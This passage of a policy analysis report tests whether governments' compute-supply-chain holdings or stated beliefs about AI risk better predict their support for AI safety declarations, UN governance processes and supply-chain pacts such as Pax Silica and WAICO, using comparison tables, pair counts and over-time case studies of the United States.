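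Like the New Delhi declaration, the statement offers access to technology and requires almost nothing in return. Signing it is therefore evidence that a government was willing to associate itself publicly with Washington's approach, but hardly evidence that it would oppose a particular safety rule.

According to Brussels Report, Helberg also said that Pax Silica would shape an alternative to initiatives such as the UN's Global Digital Compact. He thought the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments. The leverage version of the material explanation predicts this argument, because a country that already sells most of the technology gains when others don't build their own. The argument also matches what Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit about self-sufficiency.

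### WAICO and what China can offer

Twenty-nine governments signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation, whereas Pax Silica is a political declaration with projects attached. Agreements creating such organisations usually need ratification at home, and members usually pay dues and vote on the organisation's activities. An analyst should therefore record signature and ratification separately, because a government that signs but never ratifies has done little more than one that signs a summit declaration.

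China offers other countries compute, open models (models that anyone can download and run) and training for their specialists. Open models cost almost nothing to share, because a copy given to Kenya takes nothing away from a Chinese user. Training is also fairly cheap, but compute is expensive and China is short of it. A government that joined WAICO for models and training is therefore more likely to get what it wanted than one that joined mainly for compute. Even so, open models are of limited use to a country without chips to run them on.

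The American and Chinese sides control different parts of the compute supply chain, as well as different amounts of it. Pax Silica's members, together with Taiwan, control the chokepoints in chip design, lithography and fabrication, while China controls gallium and rare earths. Without those materials, factories in Taiwan and the Pax Silica countries would eventually stop. This helps explain why Pax Silica has recruited countries with minerals as well as countries with chip companies.

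China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to closed, exclusive groups, iFeng reports. Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". But *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China has used its own near-monopolies on minerals to retaliate in the tariff war. Its complaint is therefore better evidence of which chokepoints hurt it than of a general belief in open supply.

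### Kazakhstan, India, the Netherlands and Canada

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then WAICO, and by mid-August it was the only country known to belong to both. It scores zero on all three measures of holdings, but it has significant reserves of minerals that advanced chips require. At the June summit, Helberg announced plans for a joint American-Kazakh economic security zone to protect mineral supplies. The access version predicts that a country with no recorded AI compute will accept help from anyone who offers it, as Kazakhstan did. Its minerals also give both powers a reason to tolerate its dual membership, though reserves in the ground aren't yet a chokepoint.

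In August, Stanciuc writes, Reuters described a draft letter in which the United States told the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement that they could not also belong to China's framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it reads. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change. If Washington did send it, Kazakhstan's answer would test the dependence version much better than its two signatures do, because the country would have to give something up.

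India joined Pax Silica two months after its founding and has since signed the other two American-led texts. It controls no chokepoint and depends on foreign chips, so the dependence and access versions both predict these decisions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some Indian observers were concerned that Pax Silica was a "club" whose members would be able to enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain. A government that expects such a club to form has a reason to join, even if the club offers little, to avoid being left outside.

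Of the countries known to be in Pax Silica, only Kazakhstan had also joined WAICO, the Chinese organisation, by August. India, another Pax Silica member, had stayed out even though China offers the access, skills and capacity-building that India asks for. A likely reason is India's border dispute with China, which neither a measure of compute nor a code for belief in AI risk would capture.

The Netherlands attended the launch in December 2025 but did not sign, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. It joined more than six months later. The leverage version could explain the delay. The Dutch government decides who may buy the machines on which ASML has a monopoly, so it has more to lose from coordinating export controls than a government with nothing to withhold. Stanciuc reports that Pax Silica pushes its members towards such coordination.

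But the Netherlands joined at the same time as Germany, Greece and the European Commission, which suggests that it may have been waiting for an EU decision. Germany took just as long, though it has no lithography monopoly. France, which controls no chokepoint in the supply chain, was more hostile. It accused Pax Silica of trying to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites. European countries' responses therefore seem to depend at least as much on the argument about technological sovereignty as on any one country's place in the supply chain. The United Arab Emirates also attended the launch without signing and joined in January, so waiting for the EU does not explain every delay.

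Canada attended the launch as a guest, along with Taiwan, the EU and the OECD, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. It has not joined. Bean reports criticism of Pax Silica for "excluding important countries such as Canada and Mexico", which implies that the decision was Washington's. If so, coding Canada's absence as a refusal would be a mistake. Its exclusion would also suggest that supply-chain value was not Washington's only criterion, because Canada had chips suited to training AI models in 2023 and Kazakhstan had none on record.

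### Why membership can't simply be used to test holdings

Excluding China, six of the sixteen governments score above zero for chokepoints: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Taiwan has endorsed the Pax Silica Declaration, and the other five have signed it. Only four of the nine governments with no chokepoint have signed: India, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Kazakhstan. An analyst could easily present this as strong evidence that holding a chokepoint shapes a government's position.

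It is nothing of the kind, because the United States built the group around the supply chain. Bean describes a "hub-and-spoke model" in which Washington tries to use each partner's comparative advantage. A country with a chokepoint is therefore more likely to be approached, whatever its government wants. The probability that a country joins is

P(joins) = P(invited) × P(accepts, if invited).

Suppose, using invented figures, that Washington invites 90% of chokepoint holders and 30% of other countries, and that 80% of those invited in each group accept. Then 72% of chokepoint holders join, compared with 24% of the others. Chokepoint holders are three times as likely to join only because Washington invites them three times as often, since holding a chokepoint has no effect on whether a government accepts.

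The obvious remedy is to compare only governments that were invited, but that leaves very few cases. Of the governments that attended the December launch without signing, the United Arab Emirates joined about a month later, the Netherlands took half a year, and Canada may never have been invited to sign. Washington has little reason to publicise refusals, so a government that quietly declined looks the same as one that was never asked. Analysts can partly correct for this by searching ministries' statements and parliamentary records for offers that never led to a signature.

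Joining can also change how much compute a country has, which is another reason to use figures from before it signed. The declaration promises trusted partners access to AI technology, and the Emirates seem to have taken the offer seriously. In February 2026 G42, the Emirati company planning the large campus in Abu Dhabi, proposed a system that would let outsiders continuously verify where its American chips are and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News. If that assurance helps G42 buy more chips, the Emirates' compute will rise partly because the country joined.

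Membership in Pax Silica is more useful as a measure of alignment with Washington. If two governments have similar holdings and stated beliefs but only one is a member, alignment may explain why they vote differently on a safety rule. The measure is imperfect, since a country can join for the investment and disagree with Washington about everything else.

### Signing a supply-chain pact and a safety declaration

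A government can want a secure supply of chips and still want strict tests for the models trained on them. Supply-chain pacts cover who makes chips and who may buy them, while safety rules cover what developers must do before and after they release a model. A pact that tracks chips could make safety rules easier to enforce, because a system like the one G42 proposed might also help inspectors find large training runs.

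Japan signed texts of both kinds within a week. On 9 November 2026 it joined eight other governments in a declaration on frontier AI, published in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Six days later it signed the San Francisco Declaration. It had already signed the AI Opportunity statement in June, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026).

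The Paris Declaration is far more specific about danger than any of the American-led texts. It names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and "model misalignment, including loss of control", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories commit to complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Developers that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, commit to having a way to shut down their models, even during training.

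| Government | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Declaration on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Founder | Signed | Not listed |
| China | Outside (leads WAICO) | Not listed | Not listed |
| Taiwan | Endorsed separately | Not listed | Not listed |
| South Korea | Founder | Signed | Not listed |
| Japan | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Netherlands | Joined June 2026 | No recorded signature | Signed |
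| United Kingdom | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| France | Only through the EU | Not listed | Signed |
| India | Joined February 2026 | Signed | Not listed |
| United Arab Emirates | Joined January 2026 | Signed | Not listed |
| Singapore | Founder | Signed | Not listed |
| Canada | Guest at the launch | Not listed | Signed |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya | No recorded signature | Not listed | Not listed |
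| Kazakhstan | Joined June 2026 (also in WAICO) | Not listed | Not listed |

Japan, Britain, the Netherlands, Finland and Norway all belong to Pax Silica and signed the Paris Declaration. Bahrain signed the AI Opportunity statement and later the Paris Declaration. So joining Washington's partnership does not rule out support for safety standards. It also does not require a government to follow Washington at the UN. Britain and South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, and two months later they voted for the UN scientific panel, which the United States voted against.

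Supporting both was a fairly light burden for Japan and the Netherlands, which have no frontier lab to regulate. The burden could be heavier for Britain, because Google DeepMind is in London, but each country's authorities set or recognise their own standards, so Britain could keep it light. The United States and China, the two countries with frontier labs of their own, are both missing from the Paris list, as the cost version predicts. The belief explanation also predicts the American absence, and it predicts Britain's signature. If China had the chance to sign, its absence is harder to explain by belief, since Xi had warned about loss of control four months earlier.

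## Comparing countries with one another

The AI summits, the G7 and the UN each leave out some governments or some kinds of proposal. An analyst therefore has to put evidence from all of them in one table to compare how well a country's holdings in the compute supply chain and its stated beliefs predict its stance. The table needs to record support for a UN-based process separately from support for binding limits on frontier AI, because a government can want the UN to run the talks and still oppose any limit on its labs.

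The two outcomes may also have different causes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the public in several countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation, while people with internationalist attitudes more strongly preferred international rules over national ones. Citizens can disagree with their governments, as in China, where respondents preferred national regulation although Beijing supports UN talks.

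### The combined table

In the table below, a government counts as supporting a UN-based process if it voted for the scientific panel, joined a statement backing international frameworks for AI, or took a post in a UN-linked body on AI governance.

Support for binding limits is harder to record, because none of these forums has voted on any. The closest substitute is the Paris Declaration of November 2026, whose signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The declaration sets no limits itself, so signing it shows only that a government accepts official rules for labs in principle.

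| Government | Territory | Ownership | Chokepoint | Frontier lab | Stated belief | US ally | UN process | Limits on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0 | n/a | Opposes | Rejects |
| China | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes | 1 | No | Supports | None recorded |
| Taiwan | 1 | 0 | 3 | No | – | n/a | No seat | None recorded |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 2 | No | – | Yes | Supports | None recorded |
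| Japan | 2 | 0 | 2 | No | – | Yes | Supports | Signed |
| Netherlands | 2 | 0 | 3 | No | – | Yes | Supports | Signed |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 1 | American-owned | 2 | Yes | Supports | Signed |
| France | 2 | 1 | 0 | No | 1 | Yes | Supports | Signed |
| India | 2 | 0 | 0 | No | – | No | Supports | None recorded |
| United Arab Emirates | 0–2 | 0 | 0 | No | – | No | Supports | None recorded |
| Singapore | 2 | 0 | 0 | No | – | No | Supports | None recorded |
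| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | No | – | Yes | Supports | Signed |
| Brazil | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | – | No | Supports | None recorded |
| Indonesia | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | – | No | Supports | None recorded |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | – | No | Supports | None recorded |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | – | No | Supports | None recorded |

The scores and codes are this report's own judgements, not published data. A reader who disagrees with one can change it and recount. A dash means a government has no usable belief code. "US ally" covers NATO members and countries that have a bilateral defence treaty with the United States.

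The evidence for the UN column is uneven. *The UN Voted to Govern AI. Only Two Countries Said No* (Moth) names Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil among the countries that voted for the panel, but it is a blog post, not an official roll call. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) records that a senior Emirati regulator and France's AI envoy chaired a UN agency's 2025 meeting on AI governance. Indonesia and Kenya are in the column because they belong to the Group of 77, which regretted the American call for a vote. The evidence is thinnest for Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues report that its leader sits on a commission that the same UN agency helped launch in July 2026.

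### Counting pairs

The test takes two governments with different positions and checks whether a predictor puts them in the right order. Under the material explanation, the government with more at stake should be the less supportive of the two. Under the belief explanation, the one with the higher belief code should be the more supportive. A tie counts as half, since the analyst would have to toss a coin:

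score = (right + ½ × tied) / number of pairs.

A predictor that carries no information scores about 50%, and one that orders pairs backwards scores less.

For example, Japan signed the Paris Declaration and China did not. The frontier-lab column can be used to predict this difference correctly, because China has frontier labs and Japan has none. Japan and Kenya have the same value in that column, because neither has a frontier lab.

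The frontier-lab column is the main test of the material explanation for both outcomes, because limits would apply to labs and a UN process might one day lead to limits. Britain ranks between countries with their own labs and countries with none because its lab has an American owner. The other three columns are checks. The comparison excludes Taiwan because it has hardly any opportunity to take positions.

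For support for the UN process, there are 14 pairs to compare, each consisting of the United States and one other government. The frontier-lab column predicts 13 correctly and ties on China, for a score of 96%. The belief code correctly predicts all three pairs it covers, but the other 11 governments have no code. Counting those 11 pairs as ties lowers its score to 61%, and the missing codes account for the whole gap between the two predictors. The British and French codes also date from September 2026, seven months after the vote on the panel, which breaks the rule requiring earlier evidence.

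The 14 pairs amount to one observation, because they all depend on what makes the United States unusual. Military spending would order them perfectly too. The most informative pair is the United States and China, which have the same scores for territory, chokepoints and frontier labs but take opposite positions on the UN. Stated belief orders this pair correctly, but so does ownership, and American export controls give China another reason to favour international rules.

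Limits on frontier AI give a better test because matching each of the five signatories with each of the ten other governments gives 50 pairs. The United Arab Emirates counts as below 2 for territory in this test. A score of 2 would raise the territory result by five percentage points.

| Predictor | Right | Wrong | Tied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 10 | 8 | 32 | 52% |
| Ownership | 10 | 8 | 32 | 52% |
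| Chokepoint | 11 | 22 | 17 | 39% |
| Territory | 10 | 25 | 15 | 35% |
| Stated belief | 3 | 0 | 47 (46 without a code) | 53% |

Neither explanation does noticeably better than chance. All 32 ties in the frontier-lab column are between governments with no frontier lab, so having a lab can't explain why Canada signed and Indonesia didn't.

A fairer comparison uses only the four pairs that both predictors cover, which match each of Britain and France with each of the United States and China. On these pairs, holdings do slightly better than beliefs. The frontier-lab column predicts all four correctly. The belief code predicts three correctly and ties on France and China, for a score of 88%, which falls to 63% if China's code is 2 instead of 1.

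That lead depends on China's absence from the list of signatories, and China may be absent only because nobody asked it to sign. If China had signed, the result would have reversed. The frontier-lab column would have scored 40% on all the pairs, and the belief code would have been right about every pair it covered.

### Without the United States and China

Removing the two largest holders leaves nothing to test on the UN process, because the other 13 governments all support it.

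On limits, 40 pairs of countries remain, and the material explanation does worse than chance. Frontier labs and ownership each score 40%, chokepoints 26% and territory 19%. Governments with more compute were more likely to sign, the reverse of the prediction. All five signatories have chips suited to training models, while Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Kenya have none on record. Britain, the only one of the 13 countries with a frontier lab, also signed. The belief code can't be tested on these pairs because only Britain and France have codes, and both signed.

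The reversal may have occurred because a promise to follow official safety standards means more to a government with the staff to write them. The organisers may also have approached mainly wealthy countries. If either explanation is right, compute is a sign of general wealth and capacity, and the chips themselves had little to do with the decision.

Alliance with the United States is an even worse predictor, at least if allies are expected to take Washington's side. The United States did not sign, so its allies should not have signed either. Five of the six allies did sign, and none of the seven other governments did. The prediction is wrong for 35 of the 40 pairs and tied for the other five, for a score of 6%.

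A score this low is informative, because reversing the prediction would give 94%. If the five signatures were distributed at random among the 13 governments, all five would go to allies about one time in 200. The pattern is probably real, but "alliance" may be the wrong name for it. The six allies are also rich democracies that meet in many of the same forums, and they backed the UN panel against Washington's wishes. They behave like a group of similar countries used to cooperating with one another. An analyst who noticed the pattern only after counting should test it on the next declaration before relying on it.

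### How much 15 governments can show

The cost version's best evidence is that the United States and China, the two countries with their own frontier labs, both failed to sign. Ten of the 15 governments didn't sign, so the probability that two governments chosen at random would both be among them is

(10/15) × (9/14) ≈ 0.43.

The belief code's result among the four coded governments would be matched by chance one time in three. Two signatures can fall among four governments in six ways, and two of those ways fit the code as well as the actual result does.

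Adding more predictors would make the comparison even less reliable. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta criticised an earlier study of acid-rain policy because it had far more explanatory factors than cases, which made its conclusions unlikely to be robust. Here, the four versions of the material explanation, plus belief, alliance, party and hosting, make eight predictors for 15 governments, only four of which have been coded for belief.

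Thresholds matter more when most countries have similar values, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also point out. Twelve of the 15 governments score 0 for ownership. France scores 1 because of a single cloud company, OVHcloud, and that score accounts for all eight pairs that the ownership column gets wrong. If France scored 0, the column's result would rise from 52% to 60%.

The governments are not fully independent either. France and the Netherlands shared one statement in Geneva, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). EU members can add to that statement. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the German minister aligned with it while speaking in a national capacity.

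Even in a small sample, a few clear exceptions can count against a sweeping claim. The Netherlands, Canada and Japan depend on American chips but have now departed from Washington's position twice, which counts against the claim that such countries always side with it. China's position counts against the claim that states with frontier labs always oppose a UN process.

The easiest improvement would be to code the beliefs of the other 11 governments, which would make 46 more pairs usable. If the belief explanation is right, Japan, the Netherlands and Canada should have higher codes than South Korea, India and Singapore. Coders who don't know which governments signed should do this work.

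### Matched pairs

Another approach is to compare two governments that are alike in most respects.

Japan and the Netherlands both supply equipment or materials that chip factories can hardly do without. Both are American allies, and neither has a frontier lab or a leading cloud company. The material explanation predicts that two such similar countries will take similar positions, and both supported the UN panel and signed the Paris Declaration. But neither text would change who controls the supply of chips or machines, so the leverage version makes no prediction about whether the two countries would support them. Their support shows only that a government can hold a chokepoint and still back safety standards for other countries' labs.

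South Korea is a closer match for Japan. The two score the same in every holdings column, both are American allies, and both founded Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but only Japan signed the Paris Declaration. No combination of these measures can explain that difference. Japan had spent three years promoting the Hiroshima process, and a declaration on standards for developers suited that work. South Korea may also not have been invited. The leaders' stated beliefs might distinguish the two countries, but they have not yet been coded for either government.

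Britain has a frontier lab, Google DeepMind, while France's Mistral trails the leaders. Britain therefore has more to lose from strict rules, so the cost version predicts that it will be more reluctant than France to accept them. The British government also describes the danger in stronger terms than the French government does, so the belief explanation predicts that Britain will be keener on strict rules. Both countries signed the Paris Declaration and support the UN process, so the positions in the table don't show which explanation fits better.

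Self-interest could explain each signature. Britain accepted rules that could burden DeepMind in London, which is slight evidence that it believed in the danger, though part of that burden would fall on Google's shareholders. France could expect standards for the most capable models to burden Mistral less than its American rivals, so it had a material reason to sign whatever it thought of the danger. A rule that covered both Mistral's and DeepMind's models would be a better test. If France tried to raise the threshold until Mistral was exempt and Britain did not do the same for DeepMind, the burden on domestic companies would explain France's position but not Britain's.

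The United Arab Emirates and Kenya both depend on foreign chips, but only the Emirates can afford to buy them in very large numbers. The two governments take the same positions in the table but differ in the partnerships they have joined. The Emirates signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations, while Kenya has no recorded signature on either.

The Emirates have also made other concessions for access to chips. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) reports that the Emirati company G42 removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Washington eased chip restrictions on the Emirates after they supported it in a conflict with Iran. In both cases Washington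 got something it valued more than a vote on AI safety. The dependence version may therefore be right that buyers face pressure but wrong about where it shows, because Washington has had little reason to use its influence on non-binding UN votes. Kenya places no large orders, so it has less to lose by annoying Washington and less to offer in return for better terms.

Kazakhstan has the same holdings scores as Kenya, but its minerals give it more bargaining power. bne IntelliNews cites an argument that punishing Kazakhstan for joining the Chinese organisation could weaken the supply chains Washington wants to diversify. The scores omit mineral reserves that a country has yet to exploit, so they understate Kazakhstan's leverage. Money and minerals don't fully explain a country's stance. Brazil, which has more compute than Kenya, became a founding signatory of the Chinese organisation, according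 to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

### Who takes part in UN negotiations

Published statistical work on governments' positions on AI is scarce, and most of it measures something related instead. The largest study, by Surasky (2025) in *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, covers all 193 UN members. Surasky measured how active each government was on two General Assembly resolutions, the American-sponsored one of March 2024 and a later one on military uses of AI. For each resolution, a government got 1 for presenting the draft, 0.5 for co-sponsoring it, 0.25 for adding its name at adoption and 0 for none of these. Surasky then sorted governments into those that barely took part (0 or 0.25 overall) and those that did more.

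The possible predictors included measures of digitalisation, online government services and readiness for AI. Others covered democracy and the rule of law, trade with the United States, China and the EU, and membership of groups such as the G20 and the Group of 77. A decision tree, which sorts countries by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about them, classified 77.6% correctly. At each step the tree picks the question that leaves the resulting groups least mixed, as measured by the Gini index:

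*G* = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂²)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of active and inactive governments in a group. An evenly split group has an index of 0.5, and a group in which 90% are inactive has an index of 0.18.

A random forest, which combines many such trees, got 74.1% right. In both models, digitalisation, democracy, the rule of law and AI readiness mattered most, while trade and bloc membership mattered less. A tree that used only trade dependence got 62% right.

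Surasky concludes that a state's domestic capacity determines whether it takes an active part. Governments with more compute were more likely to sign the Paris Declaration, which fits this conclusion. Natorski likewise links governments' uneven involvement at the UN to their diplomatic capacity, as well as to UN procedure and their interest in AI.

But the percentages are hard to judge because Surasky doesn't report how many governments fell into each group. If 62% of governments had barely taken part, an analyst could match the trade model's accuracy by calling every government inactive. Surasky also doesn't say whether the models were tested on countries they had not been fitted to, and a tree fitted to 193 cases can overfit them. Digitalisation, the rule of law and democracy tend to accompany wealth, so the rankings can't show which of them matters.

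The choice of resolutions matters too. Surasky left out the resolution China sponsored in July 2024 on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Many governments that ignored the American resolution may have worked on the Chinese one, so including it could have weakened the link between activity and digitalisation.

A government can co-sponsor a resolution without taking a position on limits, and an active government may be working to weaken a text. Iran and Russia were very active in the negotiations on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Natorski reports that they consistently tried to obstruct them. They wanted to protect the central role of states, and no measure of chips or fear of AI would capture that motive.

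### What national AI strategies reveal

Other researchers have compared national AI strategies, which reveal priorities more than negotiating positions. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They compared the meaning of the texts instead of counting keywords, and found four groups. The paper names eleven of the sixteen countries compared here.

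| Group of strategies | Members of the comparison set | Signed the Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and regulation | France, Canada, South Korea | France, Canada |
| Growth, climate and data | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil | United Kingdom |
| Economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore | Japan |
| Light treatment of every theme | United Arab Emirates | None |

The groups do not follow alliances, positions in the supply chain or stated beliefs. Japan's strategy resembles China's more than South Korea's, even though Japan and South Korea have the same holdings scores. The American and British strategies are in the same group, although the two governments are at opposite ends of the belief scale. None of the eight themes concerns catastrophic risk, so a government's strategy can appear unconcerned even when its foreign minister warns of disaster.

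Governments whose strategies stressed ethics and regulation were somewhat more likely to sign, but the sample is far too small to prove anything. Antoine and Chalmers also point out that a country's group depends on which document the analyst treats as representative. They used the 2025 American plan, and a shorter set of legislative proposals from March 2026 would have put the United States in a different group.

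*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examines whether each country's goals match its policy tools. A match does not show where a country stands on international limits, because a coherent strategy can favour or oppose them equally well. The paper gives its sample size only as "15–20" strategies.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) comes closer to this report's question. It covers eleven of the sixteen governments, including Taiwan, which was selected because it makes and enforces its own AI rules. The study checked its selection with a score made up of six equally weighted parts. One part combines compute with natural resources, and another measures participation in international AI governance. The score can't be used to predict how governments behave in negotiations, because it already includes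 some of that behaviour.

### Autonomous weapons

Rosendorf's *Predictors of Support for a Ban on Killer Robots*, published in *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2021 (IFSH, *Publications by Dr Ondřej Rosendorf*), is the closest thing to a peer-reviewed statistical study of state positions on AI, though it concerns weapons. A passage from its conclusion, reproduced by Altmetric, describes preferences as asymmetric and says it would be "exceedingly difficult" to include the countries that matter most, among them the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea, if campaigners insisted on a prohibition. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, similarly argues that the great powers resist limits to protect their military advantage and status.

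*Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) reports more recent figures on countries' positions from the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group. Twelve countries oppose a ban, 127 support one and 53 have no clear position. Five of the twelve are in the comparison set: the United States, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea. Pairing each of these five with each of the other ten governments in the set again gives 50 pairs.

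This time holdings predict countries' positions well. Territory scores 75% and chokepoints 74%, compared with 35% and 39% for the Paris Declaration. But compute is very unlikely to be the reason, because these weapons need so little of it. Countries with large data centres or advanced chip industries often also have strong armed forces and arms manufacturers, which give them a more direct reason to oppose a ban. The holdings scores can therefore predict a country's position without measuring what causes it, and the same could happen in negotiations on frontier models.

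### A benchmark from environmental treaties

Environmental negotiations provide a benchmark for how accurate a theory of national interest is likely to be. When Rowlands tested Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory on climate negotiations, its predictions were correct for 11 of 24 countries (46%).

Calculating a similar hit rate for AI requires a yes-or-no prediction for each government. One simple rule is that governments with a frontier lab refuse to sign the Paris Declaration and those without one sign. This rule is right about the United States, China, Japan, the Netherlands, France and Canada, and wrong about the other nine countries, so its hit rate is 6 out of 15, or 40%. If DeepMind is treated as purely American, the rule is also right about Britain, and the hit rate rises to 47%. Predicting that nobody would sign would have been right 67% of the time. The rule is stricter than the cost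 version, under which a country without a lab merely has no reason to object.

*Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (Schuster, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, tested Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory on 116 parties to the 2015 climate treaty. Schuster measured vulnerability to climate change with an index, and the cost of cutting emissions by each country's carbon emissions relative to the size of its economy. The theory predicted the exact category, out of four, for about a third of the countries, and "roughly" predicted about two-thirds.

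The share of exact matches exceeded the 25% expected by chance. The rough matches are less impressive. If "roughly" means within one category of the right one, random placement would have achieved about 63%, given how many countries the theory put in each category. Schuster also ranked countries by the strength of their climate pledges and divided the ranking into four equal groups, so a country could count as a "dragger" because others had promised more, even if its own pledge was costly.

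The climate theory was more accurate for countries facing high costs than for those facing low costs. The AI results have a similar weakness, since having a lab may explain why the United States and China stayed out, but lacking one explains little about who signed. Some of the climate theory's worst errors involved governments in the comparison set. It predicted that China and Kazakhstan would resist strong commitments, but by Schuster's measure both were among the countries pushing for them.

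## Following the same country over time

Two countries always differ in more ways than an analyst can measure, so even a comparison as close as Japan and South Korea proved little. Following one country over several years avoids much of this problem. Britain had the same wealth, the same main ally and nearly the same place in the compute supply chain in 2026 as in 2025, so none of these can explain a change in its position.

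Holdings usually change slowly, whereas a new government can change what a country says about AI within a day. Suppose that a country's position *P* depends on its holdings *H*, its stated belief *B*, its permanent traits *a* and everything else, *e*:

*P* = *a* + *bH* + *cB* + *e*

Here *b* and *c* measure how strongly holdings and beliefs affect the position. Subtracting an earlier position from a later one removes the permanent traits, whether or not anyone has measured them:

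Δ*P* = *b*Δ*H* + *c*Δ*B* + Δ*e*

If holdings have not changed, Δ*H* is zero, and they can't explain a change in position however large *b* is.

| Holdings | Stated belief | Position | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Changes | Changes | A purely material account |
| Steady | Changes | Steady | A purely belief-based account |
| Change | Steady | Changes | A purely belief-based account |
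| Change | Steady | Steady | A purely material account |
| Steady | Steady | Changes | Both |

The method's weakness is Δ*e*, because a new president brings a new party, advisers and donors at the same time as new beliefs. The proposals also have to be similar, because a government that signs a weak text after refusing a strong one may not have changed its mind. A country's stake in AI can also grow while its share of the world's compute stays steady. American companies, for example, had far more money in AI in 2025 than in 2023. But a growing stake should harden a government's position gradually rather than within weeks of an inauguration.

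### The United States: one reversal and a change of tone

| Date | Position or statement |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Signs the Bletchley Declaration |
| March 2024 | Sponsors a UN resolution on safe AI |
| May 2024 | Signs both Seoul texts |
| January 2025 | Donald Trump becomes president |
| February 2025 | Declines the Paris statement |
| September 2025 | Rejects global governance of AI at the Security Council |
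| February 2026 | Votes against the UN scientific panel |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump calls fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" |
| 20 September 2026 | Proposes an incident notification system to China |
| 22 September 2026 | Trump rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI |
| Early November 2026 | Trump says he doesn't mind guardrails |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump opposes "any form of robust regulation" |

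The United States reversed its position while its compute holdings barely changed. American companies' share of the world's AI compute rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but the country would have scored 3 for ownership at either date. The reversal is therefore hard to explain by material factors alone.

The change of president fits the US reversal much better. Excluding New Delhi, where signing had almost no downside, the United States took six clear positions between November 2023 and February 2026. It reversed its stance once, in the gap between positions that contained the inauguration. With five such gaps, that would happen by chance one time in five. This is weak evidence by itself, but Vance in Paris and Kratsios at the Security Council both presented the refusals as the new administration's policy.

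However, party and belief changed together. In a speech in London in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris warned that AI-made biological weapons could endanger millions of people, which would score at least 1 on the belief scale. The Trump administration scores 0, so a change in belief could explain the 2025 reversal as well as a change of party could. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a president's belief changed while the same party stayed in power.

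Trump seemed to do that in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press reported the "hoax" remark in September. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed robust regulation. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), he was speaking at talks in Shenzhen, where Xi again called for AI to stay under human control.

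Trump's statements softened while the American position stayed the same, but this doesn't properly test the belief explanation, because his belief code hardly changed. Accepting guardrails concerns the remedy, and "bad elements" is too vague to count as naming a catastrophic risk, so a coder would still give him a 0 in November. It would be a proper test only if Trump named such a risk. If American diplomats then kept refusing the same texts, that would count against the belief explanation.

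Lobbying by AI companies is another rival explanation, and domestic policy offers some support for it. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lobbying explains less of American foreign policy. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared rules on 23 September, and Trump declined the next day. Washington also voted against a UN panel that would place no burden on American labs. If company lobbying drove American policy, the government should resist rules that burden companies and ignore those that don't. It has resisted both, which fits an objection to international bodies as such.

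### American talks with China

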